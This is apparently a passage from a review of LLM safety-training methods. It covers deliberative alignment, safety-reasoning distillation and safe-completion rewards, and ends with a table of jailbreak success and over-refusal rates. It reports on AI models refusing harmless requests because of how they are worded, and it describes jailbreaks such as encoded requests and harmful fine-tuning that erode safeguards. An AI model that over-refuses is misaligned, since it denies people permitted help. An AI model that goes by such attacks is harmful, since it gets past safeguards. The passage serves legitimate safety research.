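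After later fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Zhou and colleagues' model gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model that Qi and colleagues had trained on recovery examples. Zhou and colleagues probably did not run both methods side by side, because their comparison figures for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to Qi and colleagues' published results. An improvement this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

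### Reasoning about the rules before refusing

A model trained on refusals has to work out the developer's rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then trains the model on the prompt, its reasoning and its reply, with the policy removed. The model has to learn the policy to reproduce the reasoning. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

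Training a model to connect the request to a rule in its reasoning should reduce its reliance on superficial triggers. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering XSTest's harmless questions. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much this training contributed.

In the published example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to hide payments from the police. The model decodes the request, considers the policy and replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The visible reply is as short and generic as any canned refusal, but the model had to reason about the request before producing it.

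Safety reasoning doesn't transfer reliably from one model to another. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models on the safety reasoning of seven others. Larger teachers did not always produce safer students, and weak teachers seriously harmed their students. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

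Many of the students' failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight replies to a prompt that had first produced a harmful answer, often more than half were safe. The harmful replies tended to have internal states closer to those of the student before this training, so learning to write safety reasoning evidently doesn't remove the older behaviour. Choosing the reply whose state was least similar to the earlier student's cut attack success by 28% to 35% compared with a single sample. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss in performance minimal, but the average scores they report fell by a relative 7.6% on school maths and 11.4% on MMLU.

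### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain refusals and suggest safer alternatives. Its method keeps the decision to refuse and changes what the model offers afterwards. OpenAI went further in 2025 and stopped treating refusal as the goal.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and gave a stock refusal to the one that began "Tell me how to light". The model had learned to respond to how a request sounded rather than to how dangerous the information was.

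*Safe-completion* training judges the reply instead. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear reasons for refusing. Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, general advice scores 0.6 and 1, and a dangerous full answer scores 1 and 0. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so general advice wins.

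The formula doesn't enforce the safety policy as strictly as the paper suggests. An answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.72, which is more than the fully safe advice gets. How often this happens depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe completions and one with refusals, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear. The two models were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. When it gave unsafe answers, they tended to be less harmful than the refusal-trained model's.

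On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and safety advice a higher one. Human reviewers, who compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, provide better evidence. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, and rated 90% and 87% of their replies as safe, respectively.

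This is the most direct comparison between refusing and giving a safe answer, but both models had learned to reason about policies first. A model trained on one canned sentence might differ more from a model trained to give safe answers. Yuan and colleagues did not report a separate over-refusal rate, and their main test used ordinary ChatGPT prompts instead of attacks designed to beat the new model.

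### How the alternatives compare

In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the comparison named in the first column. The rows use different models, attacks and judges, so they can't be ranked against each other. A dash marks an outcome with no comparable test. The first row is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, where the range depends on how much utility data they added. The over-refusal result for recovery examples comes from Xue and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 on harm-removed prompts.

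| Method and comparison | New attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Harmful answers after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal, against original model | 74% → 0–24% | 3% → 6–61% | – | – |
| Recovery examples, against original model | 65.6% → 19.0% (GCG) | 22% → 67% | 51.8% → 49.5% (AlpacaEval) | 15.4% → 3.8% (database queries) |
| DeRTa, against ordinary refusals | 70.6% → 8.8% | 18.8% → 64.0% | 81.9 → 81.4 (three tests) | – |
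| DeRTa with borderline examples, against ordinary refusals | 70.6% → 13.2% | 18.8% → 18.0% | – | – |
| ReFAT on Mistral, against ordinary refusals | 57.5% → 16.6% (GCG) | 11.6% → 11.6% | 6.70 → 6.94 (MT-Bench) | – |
| Staged-Competence, against ordinary DPO | 37.4% → 20.9% | Near zero for both | 0.9–3.0 points lower (MMLU) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues' reward, against original Llama 2 | 47.8% → 18.6% (GCG) | – | 32.3% → 32.1% (school maths) | 88.9% → 1.8% (harmful examples) |
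| Deliberative alignment, o1 against GPT-4o | Fewer | Fewer | – | – |
| Safe completions, against refusal training | – | – | Preferred 53% to 30% | – |
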